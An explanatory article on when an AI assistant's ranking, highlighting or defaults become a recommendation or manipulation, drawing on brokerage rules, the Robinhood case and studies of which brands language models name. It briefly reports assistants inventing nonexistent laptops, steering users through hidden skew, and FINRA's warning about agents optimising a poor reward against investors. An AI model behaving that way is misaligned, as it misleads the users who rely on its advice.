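# Ranking, Highlighting and Defaults in AI Assistants: When Presentation Becomes Recommendation or Manipulation

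## Basic concepts and the choices that assistants present

An AI assistant is a conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers a user's requests and may also act for the user. When people ask one what to buy or where to put their savings, it usually lists a few options in some order and describes each. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have long studied how such arrangements on shop shelves, paper forms and websites affect people's choices. Assistants raise the same question of when an arrangement amounts to a recommendation and when it amounts to manipulation, meaning illegitimate influence on a choice.

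A user might ask an assistant, "Which index fund should I buy?" An index fund holds the shares or bonds in a published index, such as the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and tries to match the index rather than beat it. Thousands of these funds exist, and many track the same index, so the assistant has to choose which ones to mention, which of those to put at the top, and how to describe them. If one fund charges 0.03% a year and another that tracks the same index charges 0.09%, the assistant can truthfully say that the more expensive fund charges three times the fee, or that it costs six dollars a year more on a holding of $10,000. A user who reads only the first description will probably care about the fee, but one who reads only the second may well not.

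An assistant helping a user choose a fund has no wholly neutral way to present the options. A list of every fund would overwhelm the user and would still put one fund first. Alphabetical order favours funds whose names begin with A. Random order favours no fund across many users, which is a real gain, but each user still sees some fund first. Sorting by fee treats all sellers alike, though it suggests that the fee is what matters. If the assistant declines to name any fund, the user is left with whatever the brokerage's search page shows. But these presentations are not all equally slanted. Hardly anyone would consider sorting by fee equivalent to sorting by what each fund company pays.

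### Some vocabulary

Choice architecture is the way somebody selects, orders, describes and presets options, which affects what people choose. A supermarket manager who puts the shop's own cereal at eye level is practising it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing any option or changing its price by much, such as placing fruit rather than chocolate beside the canteen till.

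A default is the option that takes effect if the user does not choose another. For example, an office printer may print on both sides of the paper until somebody changes the setting. A dark pattern is an interface design that deceives users or impairs their ability to choose freely. The standard example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. Financial regulators use the term "digital engagement practice" for a design feature that a trading app uses to influence what customers do, such as a phone alert about a share that has jumped 10% since the morning.

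The categories overlap. A pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a plane ticket is a default, and many people would also call it a dark pattern. Steering is a more general word for any presentation that shifts choices towards options the presenter favours, whether or not that is wrong.

### Effect, recommendation and legitimacy

People who argue about a design are often answering different questions. One is whether the presentation changes what people choose, which can be tested by showing two versions to randomly chosen groups and comparing what they pick. Another is whether a reasonable person would take the presentation as a suggestion to choose a particular option. The answer depends on how the presentation reads in context, and in brokerage it has legal consequences because the rules attach duties to a recommendation. A third is whether the influence is illegitimate. Philosophers disagree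 on this question, and no experiment can settle it by itself.

An alphabetical list can influence choices without reading as a recommendation, and its legitimacy may depend on why an item comes first. If a brokerage page lists "All funds, A to Z", the order very likely affects purchases, since attention concentrates near the top of a list. Yet nobody would read it as advice to buy the first fund, and it is hard to see whom the brokerage has wronged by using the alphabet. Now suppose the brokerage renames its own expensive fund so that the name begins with "Aa". The page still reads as a directory, but the fund is at the top because the brokerage chose a name to put it there, which plausibly makes the ordering illegitimate.

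A measured effect on users' choices does not by itself show that an assistant made a recommendation, let alone that it manipulated anyone. An assistant can also make a recommendation that has no effect, since "Buy this one" is a recommendation even when the user ignores it.

### How an assistant differs from a page

A page of search results shows the user that other results exist, while an assistant typically gives one reply with a handful of names. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares this with older kinds of choice architecture. A retailer stocks shelves from a known catalogue, a search engine ranks pages that already exist, and a shopping platform's recommender system ranks the platform's inventory. A language model, the kind of system underneath an assistant, generates brand names from statistical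 patterns in the text it was trained on. There is no list to inspect beforehand, so the only way to learn which brands it tends to name is to ask it repeatedly and count.

Malthouse and colleagues asked each of six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 40 times for up to five brands in each of five product categories, which gave 1,200 lists. For each brand they computed the brand recommendation probability, which is the share of lists in which the brand appears, and the mean reciprocal rank, which also takes account of its position. A brand scores 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 when it is absent, and its mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores over all the lists. Two brands can have the same mean reciprocal rank but very different recommendation probabilities. A brand that comes second in every list has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.5, and so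 does a brand that comes first in half the lists and is missing from the rest, although half of the users would never hear of it.

The models' lists left out large, established brands. Every list of cordless drills included DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi, and since a list could hold only five names, Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. L.L.Bean was missing from every list of hiking jackets, and Braun and Philips from every list of coffee makers. The setting was artificial because the models returned only names, had no information about the user and could not search the web. A consumer product that searches before it answers may well name other brands, but it also has to leave out most of the market.

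A user also cannot tell from one reply what a second attempt, or another assistant, would have produced. The Swiss Foundation for Consumer Protection asked ChatGPT and Claude which laptop to buy and told them to justify the choice transparently. According to Swissinfo's *How AI chatbots can make you buy almost anything*, the answers differed widely, it was unclear how the assistants had reached them, and some of the laptops did not exist.

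A page also shows much the same text to every visitor, whereas an assistant writes its text for the person who asked. What that person has said affects which options appear. In a further round, Malthouse and colleagues described a shopper's needs without naming any brand. One imagined customer watches YouTube tutorials, spends weekends building things and wants a drill that is good enough for most home projects. With descriptions like this, Craftsman went from no appearances to 35.4% of the lists, while L.L.Bean reached only 5.4%. When the researchers borrowed phrases from the two companies' own marketing, Craftsman rose to 81.3% and L.L.Bean to 88.5%. So the models already had information about both brands, and whether they listed them depended on the wording of the request.

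This gives follow-up questions an importance they lack on a web form with fixed fields. An assistant that asks about budget is likely to produce a different list from one that asks about performance, and the user sees only the question the assistant asked. An assistant may also have information that the user did not mention in this conversation, from earlier conversations or from records the user has connected. Some assistants can also carry out the choice.

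### Assistants in shopping and personal finance

ChatGPT with linked financial accounts is the clearest case of an assistant with detailed knowledge of its user. OpenAI introduced account linking on 15 May 2026 in *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). The preview was for American subscribers to the Pro plan, and OpenAI added the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. Users link their accounts through Plaid, a company that connects banks to other firms' apps, and can choose from more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then see balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see full account numbers or change anything in the accounts. It can also store what users mention about their finances, such as a loan from their parents, and use it in later conversations.

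OpenAI illustrated the difference with two answers to a request for a plan to save a little more. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave generic tips, such as canceling subscriptions, waiting 48 hours before large purchases and setting up an automatic transfer. With linked accounts, it cited the user's spending since February, proposed monthly caps for dining ($450) and shopping ($300), and advised an automatic transfer of $500 a month. The second answer is more useful, but it is also harder to doubt. The user had spent about $1,620 on dining and drinks between 1 February and 9 May, or roughly $500 a month, so a cap of $450 would save about $50 a month. ChatGPT estimated $150 to $250. Figures from a user's own bank account make the claims beside them seem precise, and few users will check the arithmetic.

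Finance professionals helped OpenAI evaluate the feature, and the company reported that the default model scored 79 out of 100 on a benchmark that combines response quality and accuracy. The published description does not mention any check on whose products the answers favour. Such a check will matter more as the feature grows. OpenAI wants users to be able to get a credit card recommendation, see their odds of approval and apply for the card inside ChatGPT, with the financial software company Intuit as a partner.

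Competitors offer similar features. Google's Gemini can analyse spending, and on 5 November 2026 Anthropic began to roll out a personal finance feature for paying American users of Claude. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* that the feature covers up to two years of transactions, cannot move money and carries no sponsored financial recommendations. Operators differ on sponsored recommendations, and ChatGPT already shows advertising.

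On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called dots, make purchases for Pro subscribers in the United States. The user must review the items and the total, then approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. For now, this approval screen is the user's last chance to notice that a cheaper option was missing. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, quotes the company as expecting that users will later delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or time. Some companies, including Amazon and United Airlines, block agents from buying, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so an agent may be unable to complete the purchase that suits its user best.

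ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom use it to compare products and decide what to buy, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The company said in May that more than 200 million people a month asked ChatGPT questions about money. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI services to American retail sites was 91% higher on Cyber Monday 2026 than a year earlier. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, while AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. For now, assistants influence purchases almost entirely through what people read.

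People are more cautious with investments. Verasight's *Three-quarters of Americans haven't used AI to manage money or investments* surveyed 1,000 adults in March 2026 and found that 11% had used AI to research investment options and 5% had made a specific investment based on what they learned. Five per cent of American adults is still about 13 million people. Fortune (2026) reported that younger people are more likely to have used AI for financial advice. Commercial Record (2026) covered a larger poll from the same spring, which found that only about 3 in 10 adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise for managing money, compared with about 8 in 10 for financial advisers.

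Low confidence in an assistant probably gives people less protection from steering than one would hope. Swissinfo notes that users tend to regard chatbots as neutral advisers. Someone can doubt that an assistant knows much about bonds and still not suspect that it favours one company's bond fund.

### Trading apps as a precedent

Research on how assistants present options is only a few years old. Trading apps, which ordinary customers use to buy and sell shares on their phones, have a longer record and are a useful precedent because their financial effects can be measured. A brokerage logs the time and price of every order, so a researcher can see what customers bought after a share appeared on a "top movers" list and what they earned or lost on it. It would be much harder to estimate how much money a customer loses by being steered to the second-best laptop.

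Trading-app features are also simple enough that an experimenter can add or remove a popularity list, a notification or a preset order size without changing the rest of the app. An assistant's reply mixes selection, order, tone and argument in a few paragraphs, and changing one of them tends to affect the others. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain have also examined digital engagement practices, and the Canadian and British ones have run randomised experiments with mock trading apps. They could build on brokerage law, which already had to distinguish a recommendation from information.

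Trading apps are only a partial precedent for AI assistants. An app may show thousands of customers the same list, which an investigator can screenshot, but two people who ask an assistant the same question may get different funds and different reasons. Evidence from trading apps is therefore a better guide to the effects of order, highlighting and defaults than to those of a well-worded explanation or a leading question.

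## When a list becomes a recommendation: brokerage rules and investigations

A broker who recommends a share owes the customer a duty that a broker who only carries out an order does not. When people traded by telephone, it was usually clear whose idea a trade had been. By the end of the 1990s, American brokerages also ran websites with research reports, stock screens and email alerts. A customer could see a share on a page and buy it without speaking to anyone, and the brokerage could plausibly say that the customer had found it alone.

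NASD's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001) addressed which of these pages and messages count as recommendations. NASD, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) later took over its role. Under NASD's suitability rule, a broker who recommended a security needed reasonable grounds to believe that it suited that customer, given what the customer had disclosed about other holdings, finances and needs. A volatile technology share might suit a young investor but not a retired customer who needs the money next year.

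### The factors in the 2001 notice

According to NASD, whether a communication is a recommendation depends on all the facts and circumstances. No single factor decides it, and NASD refused to set a bright-line rule.

The test for a recommendation is objective and depends on how a customer would reasonably interpret the communication, given its content, context and presentation, not on what the broker meant. A brokerage can therefore make a recommendation by accident. The test is also easier to apply to software because it doesn't require anyone to establish intent.

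The same content can be a recommendation in one context and not in another. If a broker sends a research report because a customer asked for it, the broker may not have recommended anything, even if the report's author rates the share a "buy". Sending the same report with a note urging the customer to act on it is more likely to count as a recommendation.

The note turns the report into what NASD termed a "call to action", meaning a suggestion that the customer trade. For example, "This fund charges 0.03% a year" is data about a fund, while "This fund would be a good home for your savings" suggests buying it. The association of state securities regulators, which had worked on the guidelines, similarly contrasted general, largely neutral information with a more targeted call to action, but conceded that a lot of grey area remained (NASAA, 2001).

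The more closely a message about a security is tailored to a specific customer or a targeted group, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. But tailoring is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. NASD accepted that a brokerage could send research only to its "premium" customers without recommending anything. It also warned that a brokerage could incur suitability obligations by urging a large group of customers to buy a security.

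Firms may also have to consider how far a communication's wording or presentation would reasonably influence an investor to trade. This is the most awkward factor because even an alphabetical list influences purchases, so influence alone cannot make a communication a recommendation. It makes more sense as a supporting factor. When a message already reads as a suggestion, urgent wording or a prominent position strengthens that reading.

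NASD told firms to be especially careful when sending customers unrequested, specific information about a security. It said they should consider how the information reached the customer, what it contained and who originally produced it. It made no difference whether an employee or a computer program had decided to send it.

Under the objective test, a disclaimer does not undo a recommendation. If a message urges the customer to buy a share, a reasonable person will take it as a suggestion to buy, even if it also says "this is not a recommendation." Otherwise any broker could avoid the duty by adding a footnote. NASD did see some use for disclaimers, since telling customers that general information takes no account of their finances may help them understand that it is only general information. But an assistant that tells a user which fund to buy gains very little by adding that this is not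 financial advice.

### Search tools on both sides of the line

NASD gave examples of communications that would generally not be recommendations. One was a library of research reports and news on the brokerage's website. Another was an alert that a customer had chosen to receive about a share on their watch list.

The most useful example for assistants is a tool that lets customers search a broad range of shares and funds and rank the results by any criterion. A related tool screens a wide range of securities, such as every exchange-listed share, for companies that meet broad, objective criteria. A customer might ask for all the companies in one sector whose earnings grow by 25% a year. The brokerage supplies the data and software, and the customer decides what to look for.

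These examples apply only if the tool does not favour securities that the brokerage has rated a "buy" or in which it makes a market, meaning it stands ready to buy and sell them on its own account. The screening algorithm also may not rely on subjective factors that the brokerage has devised. A tool programmed to rank the firm's own securities higher is not covered, even if the customer presses the sort button.

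However, NASD warned only that a change in the facts behind an example could change the answer, not that every skewed tool makes a recommendation. A skewed tool therefore falls under the general test of how someone would reasonably read the communication. That test has a serious weakness, because the better a brokerage hides the skew, the less its list reads as a recommendation. Customers will see a suggestion if the top results are labeled "Our picks", but they will see data if the brokerage hides the skew and labels the same results "Search results".

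NASD counted a message as a recommendation if it encouraged a targeted customer to buy a particular security, or if it was an email urging customers to buy from a list of technology shares with "buy" ratings. It also counted purchase suggestions that a brokerage sends after analysing a customer's financial or online activity, whether or not the customer knows about the analysis.

Suppose a customer enters an investment goal, age, financial condition and tolerance for risk into a portfolio tool. If the tool replies with a general mix, such as 60% shares, 20% bonds and 20% cash, it does not trigger the suitability rule. If it lists specific securities to buy or sell, it makes a recommendation. A brokerage cannot necessarily avoid the duty by splitting the process into steps. A suggestion to change the mix, followed by a list of securities that would achieve the change, could amount to a recommendation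 even if neither step would do so alone. People usually ask assistants for advice this way, one question after another.

### The duty that follows today

Brokers' main federal duty now comes from Regulation Best Interest, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. A broker that recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest and may not put its own interest first.

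The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out the rule's four components in its 2023 opinion *Robinhood Financial LLC v. Secretary of the Commonwealth* (available on FindLaw). The broker must disclose in writing the material facts about the relationship, including conflicts of interest. It must use reasonable diligence, care and skill, and have a reasonable basis for believing the recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest. It must also have written policies to identify and mitigate conflicts, and other policies to make sure it complies with the whole rule.

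All four components depend on a recommendation. Suppose two funds track the same index but charge different fees. A broker that recommends the more expensive fund because the fund company pays it for sales must disclose the payment and have a reasonable basis for thinking the fund is in the customer's best interest. Such a basis would be hard to find if the fee were the only difference. A broker that displays the same fund at the top of a page without recommending it has neither duty under this rule. When the SEC adopted the regulation, it said the rule would not apply to self-directed or otherwise unsolicited trades.

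### Massachusetts against Robinhood

Massachusetts considered the federal standard too weak and adopted its own rule in March 2020. Brokers who give investment advice or recommend securities in the state must act as fiduciaries, owing the customer care and loyalty and advising without regard to anyone else's interests. The state brought its first enforcement action under the rule on 16 December 2020 against Robinhood, a commission-free trading app that was especially popular with young, inexperienced investors, according to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Galvin Charges Robinhood Over Gamification and Options Trading* (2020).

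The state's case covered lists, system failures and the approval of risky options trading. According to the Massachusetts Securities Division's *Administrative Complaint*, Robinhood's home screen showed new customers a "first list" of shares that the company had chosen for their popularity on the app. A section called "Popular Lists" offered thirty categories, from "100 Most Popular" and "Top Movers" to cannabis and agriculture. Robinhood gave every customer the lists by default and did not check whether the securities on them were suitable. Customers who had not yet traded could get a phone notification that began "Can't decide which stocks to buy?" and led to the 100 most popular. Robinhood earned more when customers traded more, because the trading firms that executed their orders paid it.

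The Massachusetts Securities Division compared this to a broker who hands a customer a list of securities, pretends to be surprised when the customer buys from it, and then denies having recommended anything. It also described a customer with no investment experience who made 12,748 trades in 2020, about 92 a day, though we can't tell from that figure whether the lists caused any of the trades. The complaint alleged only that the lists had the potential to influence what inexperienced customers bought.

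SIFMA, the brokerage industry's trade association, defended Robinhood in May 2021 in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association* (2021). It argued that "recommendation" is a term of art for advice tailored to a particular customer or group. It said a popularity list sent to everyone is more like an advertisement or a market report, which regulators had long treated as general information, and that Robinhood's notifications were no different from the news alerts NASD had approved. SIFMA warned that if every list or prompt counted as a recommendation, brokers would stop offering useful facts and cheap self-directed accounts would become more expensive.

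This argument relies too heavily on tailoring. NASD said tailoring makes a recommendation more likely, and expressly said that a message to a large group could trigger the duty. The comparison with news alerts is also weak, because the customers in NASD's example had subscribed and chosen what they would receive. Nothing suggests that Robinhood's new customers had asked for help deciding what to buy.

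SIFMA had a stronger argument about content. The notification named no share, and a list of a hundred shares is only a weak suggestion to buy any one of them. Popularity is also an objective count, and the state did not allege that Robinhood had moved particular companies up the list for money.

The courts never resolved whether Robinhood had made recommendations. Robinhood sued to stop the proceedings, and the case depended on whether the state had the power to make its rule. A trial judge decided in March 2022 that it did not, but the state's highest court reversed that ruling on 25 August 2023, as the retirement advisers' association NAPA reported. The court held that Regulation Best Interest sets a minimum that states may exceed. Robinhood still maintained that it made no recommendations, which the court, in a footnote to its opinion (available on FindLaw), called a dispute of fact that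 did not affect the legal questions before it. The court sent the case back.

Robinhood settled with the Massachusetts Securities Division in January 2024 and paid a $7.5 million fine, which also covered a data breach in 2021. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations about the app. The Division's *Consent Order* (2024) criticised Robinhood for failing to properly supervise its lists, notifications and other digital features, but did not find that any of them was a recommendation or that the company had broken the fiduciary rule. InvestmentNews quoted a statement saying that the order also did not find that the app's features had influenced customers negatively.

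The settlement let Robinhood keep its lists but changed how it could present them. In Massachusetts, the company had to label lists that used its own data, so that customers would not mistake popularity on Robinhood for popularity in the whole market. It also had to give up confetti, features that imitated games of chance, and general notifications that promoted particular lists. More than three years after the complaint, there was still no ruling on whether a default popularity list is a recommendation.

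### The SEC asks the same question

While Massachusetts was pursuing Robinhood, the SEC was considering whether its own rules were adequate. In August 2021 the SEC's *Request for Information and Comments on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Digital Engagement* invited views on digital engagement practices. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the SEC's examples included notifications, curated lists and chatbots, and the SEC asked when such features amount to recommendations.

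Lawyers for investors answered that many of them already do. Meyer (2021) wrote *Request for Comment on Release 34-92766* on behalf of the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers. Meyer argued that a popularity list on the home screen is no different from a list a broker hands to a customer, and should count as a recommendation. The brokerage provides it by default, without the customer asking. Meyer also pointed out that firms design badges, contests and similar features specifically to persuade people to trade.

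The point about design is weaker than it looks. An objective test concerns how a feature reads, so a firm's wish to increase trading does not by itself turn a list into a recommendation. The point about defaults is better, because defaults differ from NASD's search tool in who decides that popularity matters. A customer who sorts shares by popularity has made that decision, while a new customer who opens an app and finds the popular shares already there has not made it.

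Still, it seems too strong to call every default popularity list a recommendation. A table headed "Most traded today" reads much like a newspaper's market page. If the same table opens after a notification with the text "Can't decide which stocks to buy?", it reads like an answer to that question. NASD's principle that separate steps can add up to a recommendation fits the second case fairly well, although the number of stocks on the list still counts against calling it one. Data on whether popularity lists change what people buy would help assess their likely influence, but would not settle how people interpret them.

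The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *211029 CCMC Comments RFI Digital Engagement Practices SEC* (2021) called additional regulation of digital engagement practices unwarranted. But according to InvestmentNews' *SEC inquiry into online brokers could redefine recommendations*, some lawyers expected the SEC to broaden the meaning of "recommendation", which would have brought more self-directed brokerages under Regulation Best Interest.

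### A proposal based on conflicts of interest

The SEC instead proposed a rule that would apply whether or not a firm had made a recommendation. *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) covered technologies that "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct" investment behaviour or its outcomes, and the SEC discussed large language models among them. The rule would apply when a firm used such a technology to engage or communicate with investors (Seward & Kissel, 2023).

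Regulation Best Interest applies when a brokerage makes a recommendation. The proposal would have kept that regulation and added a rule that applied when a brokerage used a covered technology with an investor. If that use put the brokerage's interests ahead of the investor's, the brokerage would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

A rule about conflicts would have dealt directly with hidden skew in a search tool. Suppose a brokerage trains its ranking system to maximise revenue, and the system learns to put funds that pay the brokerage near the top. Customers see a plain list and notice no suggestion, so the list might not count as a recommendation, but the conflicts rule would still have covered it. The SEC was concerned about both intentional and unintentional conflicts, and about scale, since one ranking system can affect far more customers than one biased broker.

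Critics doubted that a new rule was needed. The law firm Ballard Spahr asked whether the proposal was "a solution in search of a problem" and suggested that existing disclosure requirements could deal with self-serving uses of technology. That answer is reasonable where a rule requires disclosure and customers see and understand it. It is less convincing for a ranking that falls outside Regulation Best Interest, because the regulation requires firms to disclose conflicts only when they make a recommendation.

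The objection about cost was stronger. Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* warned that firms would need extensive governance, extensive testing and detailed policies. The SEC had also defined the technology very broadly. Its discussion covered machine learning but also lookup tables and correlation matrices, which financial firms have used for decades. A brokerage could have faced a lot of paperwork over ordinary software that nobody suspected of harming customers. A narrower rule about rankings that favour the firm's own products or sellers who pay it would have avoided much of this, though it might have missed other conflicts of interest.

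In June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal and a batch of others in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), saying that it did not intend to finalise them. Any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal. American brokers' duties under Regulation Best Interest therefore still depend on whether there is a recommendation.

### Ontario's sweep and the Canadian line

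Canadian regulators have gone further in treating design as possible advice. The Ontario Securities Commission (2025) published Staff Notice 33-760 on 22 October 2025 after a compliance review of online investment firms. The review covered automated advisers, online dealers and crypto platforms, according to Investment Executive's *OSC flags concerns with firms’ digital tactics*. Wealth Professional's *OSC asks* reported that lists of trending assets and push notifications had become common.

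The Ontario Securities Commission was more concerned about digital engagement practices that encouraged further trading than about those some firms used to help clients save or secure their accounts. It was also concerned about firms without adequate policies for supervising these practices, but it did not object to the practices as such.

In the notice, the regulators also said that a feature could be advice if a firm linked it to specific products or used it to influence investment decisions, according to *OSC Report On Digital Engagement Practices* (2026) by the law firm Borden Ladner Gervais. Firms should consider this when they design a feature, and if it does give advice, they must determine whether the investment is suitable for the client. The regulators also identified a possible conflict of interest where a firm earns more when its clients become more active.

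Read literally, "influencing investment decisions" would cover an enormous number of designs, including a warning that crypto assets are risky. The regulators approve of helpful prompts, which suggests that they did not mean this. But under the Ontario approach, a firm cannot assume that a trending list or a notification is only a matter of presentation just because no employee has told the client what to buy.

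The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which oversees investment dealers, has defined a recommendation in more detail. Its *Guidance on order execution only account services and activities* applies to accounts in which clients make all the decisions and the dealer may not recommend anything. Under the guidance, a recommendation is a communication that a reasonable client would take as endorsing a specific investment decision. "Now is a good time to buy security X" is a recommendation even when every client receives it, and a dealer cannot avoid the prohibition by stating that the message is not tailored. The American industry argued nearly the opposite in the Robinhood case.

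CIRO allows dealers to offer tools that filter investments by fee, risk rating or other objective criteria. The client should choose the criteria and the number of results, and the tool should search everything the dealer offers. Promoting the dealer's own products over similar ones would almost always breach CIRO's conflict-of-interest rules. Dealers may combine several tools, but they should not push clients through a default sequence that leads to a specific investment.

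### Four replies from an assistant

NASD's factors can also be used to classify an assistant's replies. Suppose a brokerage puts an assistant in its own app, so the brokerage rules certainly apply. A customer asks for all the S&P 500 index funds on offer, cheapest first, and the assistant lists them in that order. This is clearly not a recommendation, because the customer chose both the group of funds and the sorting criterion, much as in NASD's search-tool example.

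Small changes can make the case less clear. If forty funds match and the assistant mentions only five, they should be the five cheapest. If it leaves out cheaper funds because another company sells them, and doesn't say so, the customer no longer controls the search. If it adds "I'd go with the first one", it has plainly made a recommendation, however neutral the list was. The comment has the same effect as the broker's note with the research report.

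If the customer asks what index funds are available and the assistant lists the brokerage's own funds first, it is unclear whether the reply is a recommendation under the 2001 factors. It loses the protection of the search-tool example because it favours the firm's products, but a plain list of available funds may not read as a call to action. A heading such as "Best choices for new investors" would probably turn the list into a call to action. Under the Canadian guidance, the brokerage would have a conflict-of-interest problem even if the list did not count as a recommendation.

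Whether an assistant's answer is a recommendation also depends on the customer's question. If someone asks "Which fund should I buy?" and the assistant names the brokerage's fund, the answer is hard to read as anything but a suggestion to buy it. If the customer had asked "Which funds do you sell?", the same answer would be information. A web page has the same heading for everyone, but an assistant's answer takes much of its meaning from the question, so an investigator who looks only at the answer may misjudge it.

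A list built from the customer's linked accounts is usually easier to classify. Suppose the assistant sees $40,000 in savings, an approaching retirement date and a large holding in one company. It suggests selling part of the holding and names three bond funds to buy. This is clearly a recommendation under the 2001 notice, because the advice is specific and individually tailored, and it closely resembles NASD's portfolio tool. If the assistant had only suggested a general mix of shares, bonds and cash, that probably would not have been a recommendation. But if the customer then asked which funds would achieve that mix and the assistant named some, the two replies together could well be one.

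An assistant can use a customer's personal data without making a recommendation. If a customer asks which of their funds charges the highest fee, the assistant has to look at their accounts to answer. The answer is specific to that customer, but the assistant has not suggested a trade. NASD likewise accepted that a broker can gather information about a customer without recommending anything.

Finally, suppose the assistant sends an unrequested message about a share. "This chipmaker has fallen 12% today, and it could be a good time to buy" is clearly a recommendation if the assistant sends it to a selected customer. Without the second half, the case is uncertain. If the customer owns the share, the message looks like news. If they have never shown an interest in the company, they may reasonably conclude that they are expected to act. NASD asked firms to review the circumstances of this kind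 of message. If the customer had set up an alert for a 10% fall, there would be little to worry about.

These answers depend on the brokerage being able to reconstruct what happened. If it uses an assistant, it has to keep the customer's earlier questions and the data the assistant used, as well as the final reply, because a list of three bond funds may look harmless on its own but be the last step of personal advice.

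### Whom the rules bind

NASD's notice was only for its member firms, and Regulation Best Interest covers only brokers, dealers and people associated with them. A broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant and carries out no trades would not ordinarily fit that definition, even if its assistant names the same fund in the same words as a brokerage's.

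A company that sells an AI assistant might fit the definition of an investment adviser. Under the definition in the footnotes to the Robinhood opinion on FindLaw, an adviser is anyone who, for compensation, engages in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy them. Advisers owe their clients broader fiduciary duties than brokers have traditionally owed. A monthly subscription is compensation, but it is not obvious whether the company is in the business of advising on securities if the same subscription also buys help with homework and holiday plans.

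The law also excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court applied this exclusion to newsletters whose advice was impersonal. A provider could perhaps make a similar argument for an assistant that explains how index funds work. The argument would be much harder to make for one that reads a user's linked accounts and names funds to buy, because that advice is highly personal.

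*GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report from FINRA, states that FINRA's rules are technologically neutral and still apply when member firms use generative AI. A brokerage therefore cannot avoid the duties attached to a recommendation by having a language model write it. The guidance recommends that firms test their systems, monitor prompts and outputs, and consider keeping logs. It gives no new test for when an AI-generated reply becomes a recommendation, so firms still have to rely on the older guidance.

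FINRA also warns that an AI agent with a poorly designed reward could optimise its decisions in ways that harm investors. It found that firms mainly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, so many of the risks to customers had yet to arise. Those risks will be more immediate where an assistant can place trades in a brokerage account. The company that runs the assistant may then have to consider whether it has become a broker, while the brokerage that carries out the trades must still follow the rules that apply to brokerages.

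A brokerage may also be responsible for an assistant that another company built. NASD warned in 2001 that a link to another website could create suitability obligations, depending on how far the brokerage endorsed the site and on the relationship between the two companies. CIRO similarly tells dealers to check whether third-party content on their platforms could be a prohibited recommendation. So a general-purpose assistant may fall outside the brokerage rules on its own website but cause a brokerage to break them when it appears in the brokerage's app.

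These rules cover only securities. An assistant that names a credit card, a savings account or a laptop may well be recommending it in the ordinary sense, but Regulation Best Interest does not require that recommendation to be in the user's best interest. For those products, users' main legal protection has to come from other laws, including consumer law.

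## Ordering and highlighting

People rarely look at every option in a list, and they look at the top more often than the bottom. Researchers who study search engines describe this with the examination model, which separates whether people see an option from whether they like it:

chance of selection = chance that a person looks at an option in that position × appeal of the option once seen

Suppose an assistant lists two index funds that a user would find equally appealing. The user has a 90% chance of looking at the first entry and a 50% chance of looking at the second. After looking at either fund, the user has a 40% chance of selecting it to read more. The first fund therefore has a 36% chance of selection (0.9 × 0.4) and the second a 20% chance (0.5 × 0.4). If the assistant swaps the funds, their chances swap too, so the 16-point gap comes entirely from the order.

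A high position can't always make up for low appeal. A poor fund with an appeal of 0.1 has a 9% chance of being chosen from first place, while the fund with an appeal of 0.4 has a 20% chance from second. But the better fund's chance falls to 4%, below the poor fund's, if it is so far down that only one user in ten reaches it, and to zero if the assistant leaves it out.

Ordinary click records are also misleading because whoever makes a list usually tries to put the best options first, which mixes the effects of position and quality. Suppose the first fund has an appeal of 0.6 and the second 0.3. In the model, users then select them 54% and 15% of the time, so the first fund is chosen 3.6 times as often. Position accounts for only a factor of 1.8, and the remaining factor of two comes from the first fund being better. Separating the two effects requires shuffling the list.

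### Hotels in random order

The travel-booking site Expedia ran an experiment on the order of its hotel listings. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 searches from eight months in 2012 and 2013. In about a third of them, travellers saw the hotels in random order. In the rest, they saw Expedia's usual ranking, which puts the most relevant hotels first.

In the random lists, travellers clicked more on the higher hotels, although those hotels were no better than the ones below. A hotel in the top five places was about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than a comparable hotel below twentieth place, and a hotel in places six to ten was about 3 points more likely. Once a traveller had clicked on a hotel, however, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. This fits the examination model well, because position affected which hotels people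 considered, and after that they seem to have judged each hotel on its merits.

Under Expedia's own ranking, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that the higher booking rate arose because Expedia had put better matches first. Without those lists, the rate might be taken as evidence that a high position makes a hotel more attractive even after a traveller has studied it.

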